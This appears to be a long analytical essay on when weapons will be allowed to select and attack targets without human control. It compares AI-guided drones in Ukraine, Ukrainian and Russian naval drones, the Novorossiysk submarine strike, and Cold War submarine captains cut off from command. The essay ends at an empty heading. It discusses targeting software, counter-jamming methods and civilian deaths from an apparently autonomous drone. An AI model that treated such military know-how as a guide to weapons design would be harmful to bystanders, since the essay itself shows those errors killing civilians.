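The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had recorded signs of an enemy drone team in abandoned warehouses, and Russian jammers had stopped two attempts to hit them with ordinary quadcopters. For the third, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator compared the camera image with a map and agreed it was the right building. Lipa locked the drone on to it and flicked a switch that released the drone from his control. The link failed during the descent, but the Bumblebee flew on into an outside wall and exploded. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone.

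Before the link failed, the crew chose the building, judged it a military target and decided to attack it. The software kept the building in view and corrected the drone's heading and speed. Homing torpedoes did something similar in the 1940s, so these drones are new mostly in their price and numbers.

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. The pilot places a cursor over a target and selects "pixel lock", and the module flies the drone the rest of the way. Early versions worked from 400 m, and by the summer of 2025 the range had reached 2,000 m. For a drone flying at 100 km/h, that lengthens the final run from 14 seconds to 72. A bus could pull up at the target in that time, and a pilot without a link could not call off the attack. In a test that the New York Times watched, the pilot twice took back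 control just before the drone would have hit a car with a colleague in it, which he could do because his link was not being jammed.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones of this type, Russian and Ukrainian, still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A Russian drone that attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have chosen its exact target without one. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the New York Times, operators directed the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software then reportedly picked what to hit, probably the propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a building next door, and three civilians died.

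Much of the evidence comes from similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. They contained Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, and Ukrainian specialists found no antennas for remote control. The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomous targeting, because a drone without them might follow a programmed route. An unencrypted module is stronger evidence. From its images and code, the specialists concluded that somebody had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed only that the device in a photograph was its product. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls the attack the first documented case of its kind, if the findings prove correct.

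If they do, this drone flew without a link rather than losing one. People chose the place, the time and the kind of target, and the drone picked out a specific target and attacked it. That would put it on the top rung of the ladder of authority, though only within a small area and for a short time.

Ukraine's Hornet, an American-designed drone that hunts trucks well behind the front, is harder to classify. According to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026), it sends video to its operators, but its own software spots targets and steers to the strike. However, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that people remain closely involved in all the systems now deployed, above all in choosing the target. Both accounts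 could be right if the Hornet can choose its own targets but its users seldom let it. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that the precise role of the AI is very difficult to establish.

### How jamming differs from seawater

Jamming and seawater both separate a weapon from its operator, but they do so in different ways.

| | Jamming | Seawater |
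|---|---|---|
| Who controls the interruption | Mostly the enemy; sometimes a satellite provider | Nature at depth; the vehicle's owners when they choose silence |
| How long it lasts | Seconds or minutes for short-range drones, perhaps hours on long flights | Hours to weeks |
| What people hand over | Usually the last seconds or minutes of homing; in a few reported cases, the choice of target | Days of navigation and search, and possibly the attack |
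| How quickly designs improve through use | Weeks to months | Years |
| What keeps a person connected | Fibre-optic cable, other frequencies, relay drones | Surfacing, buoys, acoustic relays; cable only at short range |

Drones and uncrewed submarines also lose contact at different stages of a mission. Armies put jammers around valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery, so a drone pilot can often see the target and choose to attack it before the link fails, then leave the machine to carry out the attack. An uncrewed submarine loses contact soon after it dives, perhaps days before it meets its target, so its owners would have to approve an attack on something nobody has found yet. If jamming covers the whole route, a drone's operators are in the same position, and the drone at Zaporizhzhia may be an early example.

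Radio links can also fail without enemy jamming. Zhluktenko says that a steep dive can make the Hornet's antenna lose contact with its satellites. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska reported new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service from the American company SpaceX. After three days, every Ukrainian mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. A government that depends on a foreign supplier for its links has another reason to want weapons that work without them.

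Drone crews also have better ways to stay connected than submariners do. Nobody can jam a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that he expected such drones to become more common, and called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that worked badly against moving vehicles. Relays also help. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces in late 2025 were using cheap Molniya drones as repeaters, which let them attack supply lines 20 to 25 km behind the front. As long as these remedies work, jamming gives an army a reason to delegate but does not force it to. They are least useful for strikes hundreds of kilometres away, which are beyond the reach of a cable and would need a long chain of relays over enemy territory.

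Jammers also improve over time, while seawater stays the same. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that jamming made obsolete within three months. Engineers who solve a problem with seawater do not have to solve it again, but they also have no enemy forcing them to build a new version every season.

Heavy use reveals faults sooner. Russia launched 7,947 Molniya and Lancet attack drones in one week in the autumn of 2026, according to the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*. Many of these probably had no AI, but the figure indicates the scale of use. At that rate, software that failed once in 500 missions would fail about twice a day. A navy with six XLUUVs, each making ten voyages a year, would see the same failure about once in eight years.

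However, a crew can usually find out whether its drone hit something, often by watching from a second drone, as at Borysivka, but it may never learn who was inside the building. A drone that destroys itself on the wrong target also destroys most of the record of its mistake. As a result, the software may improve more at hitting targets than at sparing bystanders.

### Two meanings of "first"

Whether jamming or seawater brings lethal autonomy first depends partly on what counts as lethal autonomy. One possible test is when attacks that a machine completes by itself become common. Homing torpedoes and missiles passed that point decades ago, but among weapons that guide themselves by recognising images, aerial drones are well ahead. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance for the final approach spread to small quadcopters in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. However, the New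 York Times found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were far more numerous and caused most of the wounds.

According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, the military analyst Rob Lee said in December 2026 that Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniya drones and Kyiv with AI-equipped long-range Gerans. He added that automatic target recognition still made many errors. Russia's use of these drones despite the errors weakens the sceptics' assumption that immature technology will delay delegation, at least for a government that accepts civilian deaths.

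The other candidate is the first mission that a machine runs from beginning to end, which seawater is more likely than jamming to bring about. A quadcopter that flies for a few minutes doesn't need to set priorities, save energy for the return or decide when to give up a search. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes software for the final approach as a fail-safe for when the link breaks, and distinguishes it from a search over "vast unbounded areas". The New York Times reported that no autonomous weapon had yet combined long endurance with the ability to find and rank several kinds of target. A Ukrainian captain who works on these drones said that achieving this would take "a waterfall of money". An XLUUV already has the endurance, and its owners have to let it manage some of the voyage itself, even if it is unarmed.

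That last point also limits the claim, because the first missions that machines run under water may well be surveys or surveillance, which involve no lethal decision. Mission authority over an armed vehicle covers both the voyage and the attack. Uncrewed submarines began with long missions and would still need authority to attack. Aerial drones started with that authority, and their missions are getting longer.

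Lethal autonomy currently looks likely to come sooner in the air than under water. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to an area and then let it search for the target alone. He thinks sending one 200 km by itself would be risky, because an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Russia may accept that risk. According to Lee, it will build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and wants to fit them with AI. A drone of the Geran's type, flying at 180 km/h, takes nearly three hours to cover 500 km. If Russia let such weapons look for targets along the way, they would search for hours, possibly before any navy had allowed a submarine to do so. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon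 as 2027.

Lethal autonomy could still come first at sea in some countries. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), written by a US Army colonel, argues that a weapon that loses contact should generally hold its fire, with narrow exceptions that commanders have approved in advance. It also judges the risk to bystanders to be markedly higher in crowded cities than in deserts or on the open sea. A cautious government that followed this advice might allow an exception for submarines in deep water long before it allowed one for trucks in a town. The order could therefore depend on whether a country is at war, in which case it might delegate first in the air, or at peace, when it might start under water.

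### Whether the software would work with sonar

Software moves easily between aerial drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone navigation and target-recognition products that Ukrainian firms can fit to different platforms. Adapting them to a vehicle that relies on sonar would be much harder, though some parts would transfer better than others.

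Target recognition would probably transfer least well from aerial drones to submarines. A Ukrainian pilot known as Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had been trained on "motorcycles, cars, and so on". A vehicle that listens for propellers can't use those pictures and would need recordings of submarines, which navies guard closely. Simulation could supply some of the missing data, and one Ukrainian expert thinks the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone's software trained it in virtual reality. An undersea simulation would also have to reproduce how water distorts sound.

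The mathematics of homing would carry over more easily, since both kinds of weapon have to predict where a moving target will be and steer towards it. But a sonar pulse takes 6.7 seconds to reach a ship 5 km away and return, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second delivers 200 in that time. Software tuned to a constant stream of images would need a thorough redesign to work from such infrequent echoes, and torpedo engineers already have software that does this.

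Small, cheap processors would be useful in both short-range drones and uncrewed submarines. One that draws 15 watts would consume 2.9 kilowatt-hours in eight days, which a large vehicle could supply. But the designers of short-range drones have had no reason to write the software that an uncrewed submarine needs most, which must decide over several days when to follow a contact, when to leave it and when to risk a message.

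Drone warfare may influence submarines more through military habits than through shared software. Officers who have seen drones finish thousands of attacks without a communications link may be readier to trust a submarine to do the same, even though its software has little in common with a drone's and has been used far less.

The transfer would be simplest for a vehicle that came up and raised a camera above the water. After some retraining, recognition software developed for aircraft could help it identify a ship by sight. At that depth, the vehicle could normally also raise an antenna and contact an operator for instructions. If the enemy were jamming the satellite link, though, coming up would no longer restore contact, and the vehicle would have both a picture of the ship and software designed to attack without an operator.

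## Ukraine's naval drones and the move under water

Ukraine began its drone war at sea with fast boats that keep an antenna above the water, so an operator can steer them by satellite. In December 2025 it attacked a Russian submarine with a vehicle that travelled under water, where radio signals fade. The war therefore provides some of the best evidence on how quickly, and in what form, people hand decisions to machines at sea. The boats' range and armament have grown fast, but there is much less evidence that anyone has handed the choice of targets to machines, on the surface or below it.

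### Boats steered from a van

Ukraine's best-known naval drones are uncrewed speedboats that carry explosives and ram enemy ships. An operator on land steers the boat over a satellite link and watches video from its cameras, according to OKDIARIO's *Ucrania asegura haber ganado la primera batalla naval entre drones* (2026). The standard example is the Magura V5, which military intelligence uses. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has its own boat, the Sea Baby, which it first used in 2023 against the Crimean bridge. A newer type, the Sargan-3000, joined the navy in April 2026.

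| Craft | Length | Reach | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5 | 5.5 m | up to 800 km | about 300 kg |
| Sea Baby, 2025 version | not stated | 1,500 km | up to 2,000 kg |
| Sargan-3000 | 6.9 m | radius of about 1,600 km | up to 450 kg |

The Sea Baby's figures are the SBU's own. The figures for the Sargan-3000 are estimates from *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and OKDIARIO cautions that no official source has confirmed the boat's range or speed.

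The Magura V5 combines satellite navigation with an inertial system, so it could hold a rough course for a while without a satellite signal. According to *Ukraine's Naval Drone Program*, a newsletter by bmanalysis, operators watch the camera feeds of Maguras and Sea Babies and guide the boats during the critical phases. If that is right, the boat does much of the steering in transit and a person takes over for the attack. The pilot of a Bumblebee quadcopter instead flies it to the target and gives up control for the last seconds.

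Steering by satellite adds a short delay, which matters more as boats get faster. At 50 knots, the Sargan's estimated top speed, a boat covers about 26 m in one second. An operator can allow for the delay when the target is a ship at a pier. A small boat that keeps turning would be much harder to hit, so onboard software would help more against it.

In October 2025 the SBU showed journalists an upgraded Sea Baby with a range of 1,500 km, up from 1,000 km. *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) describes one version with a multiple-rocket launcher and another with a stabilised machine-gun turret. The SBU said the boats could also launch small attack drones and destroy themselves to prevent capture. Weapons that fire from a distance let the operators bring a boat home and use it again. CNEWS's *Sea Baby* (2025) also lists R-73 missiles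 and a turret that tracks targets automatically, but it confuses the surface boat with the underwater one.

An SBU general, Ivan Lukashevych, also claimed that the new boats had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting". This could mean software that marks a contact as probably Russian and leaves the decision to the operator, or software that decides by itself. The first reading fits the demonstration better, because crews controlled the boats from a van. Automatic tracking is consistent with either reading, since a turret can keep its gun on a target that a person picked.

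### A duel and a raid on Libya

On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy published a video of a Sargan-3000 sinking a Russian drone boat with a 12.7 mm machine gun, and called it the first battle between uncrewed boats. The Kyiv Independent reported that military intelligence had found the Russian craft, but could not verify the navy's account (*'First-ever battle' — Ukrainian naval drone destroys Russian unmanned boat in Black Sea*, 2026). The naval analyst Sutton (2026) also treated it as a world first in *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*.

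*Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes an operator remotely firing short bursts from the Ukrainian boat's gun at the Russian boat's hull, mast and antennas. *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (Cawley, 2026) calls both boats autonomous in its headline, which is misleading about at least the Ukrainian one. The Russian boat, which Sutton identified as an Orkan one-way attack craft, seems to have had no weapon to fire back with.

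Strachan predicted that machines hunting other machines under water would need to decide very fast because they would be out of contact. In the surface duel, an operator with a working link was quick enough, at least against a boat that could not shoot. The duel therefore doesn't support the idea that all combat between drones requires autonomy. It also doesn't refute Strachan, whose argument depends on there being no link.

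The other attacks of 2026 mainly show that the boats' reach was growing. In July the navy said a Sargan-3000 had sunk the *Izumrud*, a 62.5 m patrol ship of Russia's security service, near Novorossiysk. *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026) reports that sea drones struck the port of Sochi for the first time in September. The Kyiv Independent reported that 105 Russian vessels were hit in the Sea of Azov alone that summer.

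On 22 November, drone boats attacked the Russian corvette *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi, about 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The SBU says a "mothership" carried seven drones to the area and that they hit the corvette and a cargo ship, the *Angara*, according to UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea*. Libyan officials cited in CBS News' *Russian warship struck by suspected Ukrainian sea drones at Benghazi naval base*, however, said Ukrainian forces had launched the boats from a base in western Libya, and that defenders destroyed at least four before two reached the corvette.

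The loss of the *Merkury* is well established, whichever account of the launch is right. Satellite images described in Eurasia Review's *Libya Says Suspected Drone Boat Hit Russian Ship Near Benghazi* (2026) show the ship capsized, with only its bow above water. The attack on the cargo ship is less clear. The SBU says the *Angara* was in the port, while Libyan military sources told Reuters that a drone had hit a Maltese-flagged commercial vessel off the coast. They also said their forces had intercepted more than 20 boats late that day, which is hard to reconcile with a count of seven boats unless there was a second wave.

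A photograph of a disabled boat gives some independent evidence of the type. *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (Sutton, 2026) identifies it as a relative of the Sargan-3000 that the SBU calls Sea Baby-II.

The SBU said in a statement published by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV (2026) that the boats "detected and hit" their targets. Taken literally, this would mean that the machines did the searching, but operators may instead have found the ships through the boats' cameras. It is unclear which happened. The distance from Ukraine is not evidence of autonomy, because a satellite link can reach a boat off Libya as well as one in the Black Sea. Jamming near the port could have cut that link, but neither side's account mentions jamming.

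### The explosion at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that "Sub Sea Baby" underwater drones had blown up a submarine in Novorossiysk, where Russia had moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to escape Ukrainian attacks. The target was a Project 636.3 boat, an improved version of the diesel-electric type that NATO calls Kilo, and could launch Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukraine. In *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk*, the agency claimed "critical damage" that had effectively put the submarine out of action. It described the attack as a joint operation with the navy and valued the boat at about $400 million.

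Russia acknowledged the attack but denied that it had worked. The Black Sea Fleet said the "sabotage" had damaged no ship or submarine and hurt no crew, according to the Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage* (2025). Russia then released a video of a submarine it said was intact. The video does not show the stern, the part nearest the explosion, but does show what look like piles of broken concrete on the pier.

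Reuters confirmed where the SBU's video was filmed from the layout of the port and its piers. Together with the Russian admission, this leaves little doubt that an explosion happened there, but it does not establish what the explosion did to the submarine.

Satellite images from the company Vantor show a blast just off the submarine's stern and a large piece of the pier missing, according to TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine's Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025). The images do not settle how badly the submarine was damaged. Two neighbouring submarines had moved, but the target had not. TWZ could not confirm that the target was sitting lower in the water, and saw no sign of the emergency work that would normally follow severe damage. Plunkett and Barton, in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, thought it looked down at the stern. Kyiv Post's *Satellite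 Pix* reported an oil leak.

The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) was more sceptical. It argued that the drone had struck the corner of the pier and that the images seemed to support Russia's account, though they were "by no means conclusive". But an underwater charge can damage a submarine without touching it. One analyst put the explosion about 20 m from the visible hull, and Militarnyi's *After the Drone Strike, Russians Failed to Tow the Damaged Kilo-Class Submarine* points out that another 10 to 15 m of the stern lies below the surface. The explosion would then have been only 5 to 10 m from the stern, next to the propeller and rudders. The size of the charge, which would help to judge the damage, is unknown.

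Later evidence favours Ukraine's claim. An open-source researcher identified the submarine as B-271 *Kolpino* by comparing paint patterns in the Russian video with photographs of other boats. Only one other boat had the same pattern, and it was outside the Black Sea, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT by Paint*. Militarnyi's *Satellite Imagery* (2026) reported that the submarine was still at the same berth on 19 January 2026, while others at the base had been coming and going. Britain's Ministry of Defence also judged the submarine inoperable, according to CUAS Hub's *Ukrainian underwater drone strike puts Russian submarine out of action*.

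The submarine did not move for five weeks, although the navy said it was on duty as normal. An ordinary reason, such as a long-planned repair, could explain this, but serious damage is more likely. Nobody outside Russia has published a picture of any damage.

### How the vehicle found its way

The SBU has released almost nothing about how the Sub Sea Baby works. Army Recognition's *Ukraine claims first Sub Sea Baby underwater drone strike* noted that the first announcement lacked a detailed technical profile. An industry source told Gosselin-Malo (2025) that almost nobody had known about the operation in advance. In *New details of unique special operation*, the SBU later said that it had first destroyed an Il-38N patrol aircraft, the only one of its type in the Black Sea that could have detected the drone as it approached. This suggests that the SBU was worried about detection, but it does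 not explain how the drone was guided.

Analysts' accounts differ widely in how much authority they attribute to the vehicle itself. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with 'Sub Sea Baby' drone* says it "probably functions as a type of autonomous torpedo", following waypoints to the area before its own systems steer it to the target, though some real-time guidance may have been possible. Kyiv Post, describing an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, says operators steered the drone past obstacles and minefields, and describes a new level of remote control.

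Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* states as fact that the drone relied on programmed waypoints and autonomous guidance and took almost a week to arrive, but then says that real-time guidance "remains unclear". It gives no source for the travel time, though the figure is not absurd. CNEWS puts the port more than 500 km from the Ukrainian coast, and covering 500 km in seven days would require an average speed of about 1.6 knots.

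If the journey did take a week, any coordinates loaded before departure were a week old by the end. The attack could still succeed if the submarine stayed at its berth, or if the SBU could send the vehicle an update. The vehicle was not necessarily out of contact while submerged, but whether it could receive messages on the way is unknown.

In NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025), Sutton says the vehicle's final approach required it to pass ships and barges, go through the harbour entrance and turn sharply back towards the pier, which he called "very impressive navigation". He thought the entrance was open, whereas TWZ wrote of a drone getting past barriers that Russia had put up mainly against surface boats.

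On a route like this, an unmeasured current of a tenth of a knot would push a vehicle about 185 m off course in an hour, easily enough to miss a harbour entrance. The Sub Sea Baby therefore probably corrected its position on the way in. It might have used a satellite fix, sonar or instructions from an operator, but only an operator's instructions would have kept a person in control of the approach. Use of a satellite fix or sonar would be evidence that the vehicle could steer well, but not that anyone had let it choose what to attack.

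The SBU's video seems to come from a camera inside the harbour, which suggests that Ukrainian intelligence had broken into the Russian system. Naval News suspects that AI software produced the green boxes that label the warships. It is unknown whether the images helped to guide the drone, but they indicate that people in Ukraine could see which berths the submarines occupied and could have chosen a target before the attack.

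Three submarines lay in that part of the base. If the vehicle's software had picked one of them without approval, that would have been a limited form of target selection. Ukraine has not published any claim that this happened. On the public evidence, an operator may have steered the vehicle to the pier, or the vehicle may have followed a stored route to a place people had picked.

### Craft in use and craft on display

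The Sub Sea Baby was unknown to the public before the attack. Ukraine had already unveiled Marichka, an underwater drone designed for one-way attacks on ships and maritime infrastructure, and had disclosed another called Toloka. TWZ said it was unclear whether either was connected to the Sub Sea Baby. A promotional video calls Toloka an "autonomous underwater drone", but the video is not evidence of how the drone performs.

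Russia is expanding its own programme. StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026) lists deliveries of two surface types, Orkan and Vizir, and two underwater ones, Klavesin-2R-PM and Vityaz-D. It also mentions small attack boats that an operator steers using an onboard camera.

| Craft | Country | Where it travels | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5, Sea Baby, Sargan-3000 | Ukraine | Surface | Used in attacks |
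| Sub Sea Baby | Ukraine | Under water | One claimed attack; explosion confirmed, damage likely |
| Marichka | Ukraine | Under water | Displayed; no confirmed attack |
| Toloka | Ukraine | Under water | Displayed; no confirmed attack |
| Orkan | Russia | Surface | One reportedly sunk in September 2026 |
| Camera-steered attack boats | Russia | Surface | In use, under operator control |
| Vizir | Russia | Surface | Delivered; no confirmed attack |
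| Klavesin-2R-PM, Vityaz-D | Russia | Under water | Delivered; no confirmed attack |

Ukraine has a confirmed attack with the craft it kept secret, but none with the two it showed publicly. Defence Blog's *Ukraine unveils new Sea Baby naval drones* reported that the SBU, when it unveiled the new Sea Babies, acknowledged that it was also developing underwater systems but kept the details classified. Public displays are therefore a poor guide to what a country at war can do under water.

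### A target that stayed put

The strike is good evidence that a submerged drone can enter a defended harbour and reach a particular pier. It is much weaker evidence that a drone can judge what to attack, because the target was moored at that pier and people could establish in advance what it was and where it lay. The drone had to reach the right place and explode, which it could have done without recognising a submarine.

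That advantage disappears quickly once the target is at sea. If a submarine moves at 5 knots in an unknown direction, an hour later it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 km². After six hours the circle covers nearly 10,000 km². An uncrewed hunter would have to search that area, distinguish its target from anything else there, and either ask a person for permission to attack or attack without it. The Sub Sea Baby may have faced none of these problems at Novorossiysk.

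The setting also limited the harm an error was likely to do. A drone that missed its berth would probably have hit the pier or another Russian naval vessel. In Benghazi, the attackers used surface boats against a ship in a third country's port, and Libyans were among the ten wounded. A vehicle that searched a shipping lane would put many more bystanders at risk.

Russia's response could make the next attack harder and test a machine's judgement. Militarnyi's *Russians Block Access to Naval Base in Novorossiysk After SSU Strike* reports that Russian forces placed barges across the harbour entrance after the strike, though earlier images show that they had closed it this way before. Naval News suggested Sochi as one alternative for the fleet, but Ukrainian boats reached its port nine months later. With few safe harbours left, Russia might keep its submarines moving between berths or at sea.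 Stored coordinates would then go out of date, and Ukraine would need either to update the vehicle during its approach or to use a vehicle that could find the submarine by itself.

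## Submarine captains out of contact as a precedent

A vehicle that searched for a moving submarine and attacked it without further human approval would be doing a job that navies already give to people. For more than a century, navies have sent submarine captains to sea with permission to find and sink ships, then heard little from them for days or weeks. Captains are a closer precedent than mines in one respect, because they move about and search, as an armed XLUUV would. How far the precedent applies depends on why navies trust captains and how tightly they limit them.

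### Orders for a submarine that may not answer

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, traces what officers now call mission command to the time before radio, when a captain could receive new orders only in port or when ships met. Under mission command, a superior states the aim, provides the resources, sets some constraints and leaves the method to the subordinate. Captain Arthur Phillip, for example, had instructions to found a British colony at Botany Bay, but when he arrived in 1788 he judged Sydney Cove a better site and put the colony there. Reliable radio has made mission command less necessary for surface ships, but submarine captains still practise it routinely.

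The U.S. Navy has published some of its guidance to submarine captains in *Commander's Intent for the United States Submarine Force and Supporting Organizations* (2018). The document defines commander's intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which lets subordinates achieve that result "without further orders". It says that submarine captains have more freedom of action than anyone else in the American military, and that peacetime operations require the same skills as war and differ only in the "permission to fire".

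Other orders control that permission. A patrol area limits where the captain may operate and keeps friendly submarines apart so that they don't attack one another. Rules of engagement define what the captain may attack and in what circumstances. Standing orders cover events that planners can foresee, such as a loss of contact. Scheduled broadcasts let headquarters change any of these orders while the submarine stays silent.

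The Soviet submarines that sailed for Cuba in October 1962 had orders of this kind. Arkhipov (1997), who had been their brigade's chief of staff, recalled in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that headquarters radioed them on 23 October to take up positions in separate quadrants, keep watch and stay hidden. Their battle instructions let a captain use conventional weapons without asking only if his submarine came under armed attack. Otherwise he needed an order from the navy's commander-in-chief.

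Wartime orders can be much looser. In the First World War, Henry Stoker, captain of the Australian submarine AE2, had orders to enter the Dardanelles, sink any minelayers he saw, and then "run amok" among Turkish shipping in the Sea of Marmara. He had received almost no intelligence and had to work out for himself what that last order meant. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, which let its captains sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

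The captains were not ready to use the authority they had been given. According to the 2018 guidance, they came from a risk-averse peacetime service that had not foreseen the skills they would need, and the Navy replaced many of them early in the war. Others attacked when they should not have. On 1 April 1945, USS *Queenfish* sank the *Awa Maru*, a Japanese ship to which the United States had promised safe passage because it carried relief supplies for prisoners. The Navy had sent its submarines messages about the ship. The captain, Charles Loughlin, attacked by radar in fog without realising which ship it was, and about 2,000 people died. A court martial convicted him of negligence.

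The US Navy now expects its submarines to act alone less often. Its *Commander's Intent 3.0* (2020) contrasts the often autonomous operations of the Second World War with a future war in which submarines would coordinate closely with other forces, though it still calls decentralised command at sea a "decisive edge". (The Pacific submarine force, SUBPAC, has since added a fourth version to its *Guiding Documents* page.) The period when submarine captains had the most freedom is therefore a somewhat dated model for what a navy would allow a machine to do.

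### What happened aboard B-59

Each of the four Soviet submarines carried one nuclear torpedo. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) gives its yield as about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The crews of the American destroyers did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, and they tried to make the submarines surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the Soviet crews still feared that the charges were dangerous. Their contact with Moscow was unreliable, and Arkhipov says they followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

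On 27 October the destroyers cornered B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. Valentin Savitsky commanded the boat, and Arkhipov was also aboard. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the boat's radio-interception team, describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C in the compartments and so much carbon dioxide that men on duty fainted one after another. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022).

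| Account | Where the speaker was | Where B-59 was | Savitsky's order | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard, below | Submerged | Make the nuclear torpedo ready | He controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Ketov | On another submarine | On the surface | Dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo | A signaller blocked the way down; Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him |
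| Arkhipov | With Savitsky on the conning tower | On the surface | None mentioned | A searchlight had blinded Savitsky; when he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat |

None of these accounts is fully satisfactory. Orlov's reached the public more than thirty years later, and Ketov was not there. Arkhipov was there, but he was angry with the newspaper that had broken the story and said nothing about the nuclear torpedo or his own part. He did say, hypothetically, that a captain under fire might have dived by instinct, and that everyone aboard would then have believed they were at war. The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation. It also reports that the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years, and that a draft report they wrote in December 1962 does not mention such an incident.

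Two more officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also remembered an order concerning the torpedo. Peace News points out that they and Orlov all say it came while the boat was still submerged, which is hard to reconcile with Ketov's version unless Savitsky lost his temper twice. Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* comes close to this, since according to The American Scholar it has Arkhipov restraining Savitsky only until the boat surfaced. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the destroyer *Cony*, a second hero of Plokhy's story. According to Peace News, Slaughter exchanged signals with B-59 after an American apology, and the Soviet crew closed the torpedo tube doors.

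Sceptics doubt that the world came close to nuclear war. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the oral history contradictory and cites a historian who thought the chance of war "exceedingly small". Readying a torpedo is also several steps short of firing it. According to Arms Control Wonk, three officers' votes mattered before B-59 could fire: those of Savitsky, Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress that boat's political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

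Savitsky probably did talk about using the torpedo, since several officers remembered it, but the evidence cannot show how close he came to using it. It is easier to defend the broader conclusion of Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, that poor communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders more than once to consider using nuclear weapons.

Two features of the situation matter more for machines than the uncertain details. First, the crew did not know what the silence meant. In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started. Second, the written rule did not settle what to do, because someone had to decide whether cannon fire alongside the boat was an armed attack. Software with the same rule would have had to make the same judgement. It might have treated small explosions as signals, if its designers had anticipated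 that use, or it might have treated them as an attack and fired.

Delay may also have helped. If Ketov is right, a man blocking a narrow stairway gave Arkhipov the few seconds he needed. A computer can send an order to a torpedo tube almost instantly, so its designers would have to add such a delay on purpose.

### HMS Conqueror and the changed rules

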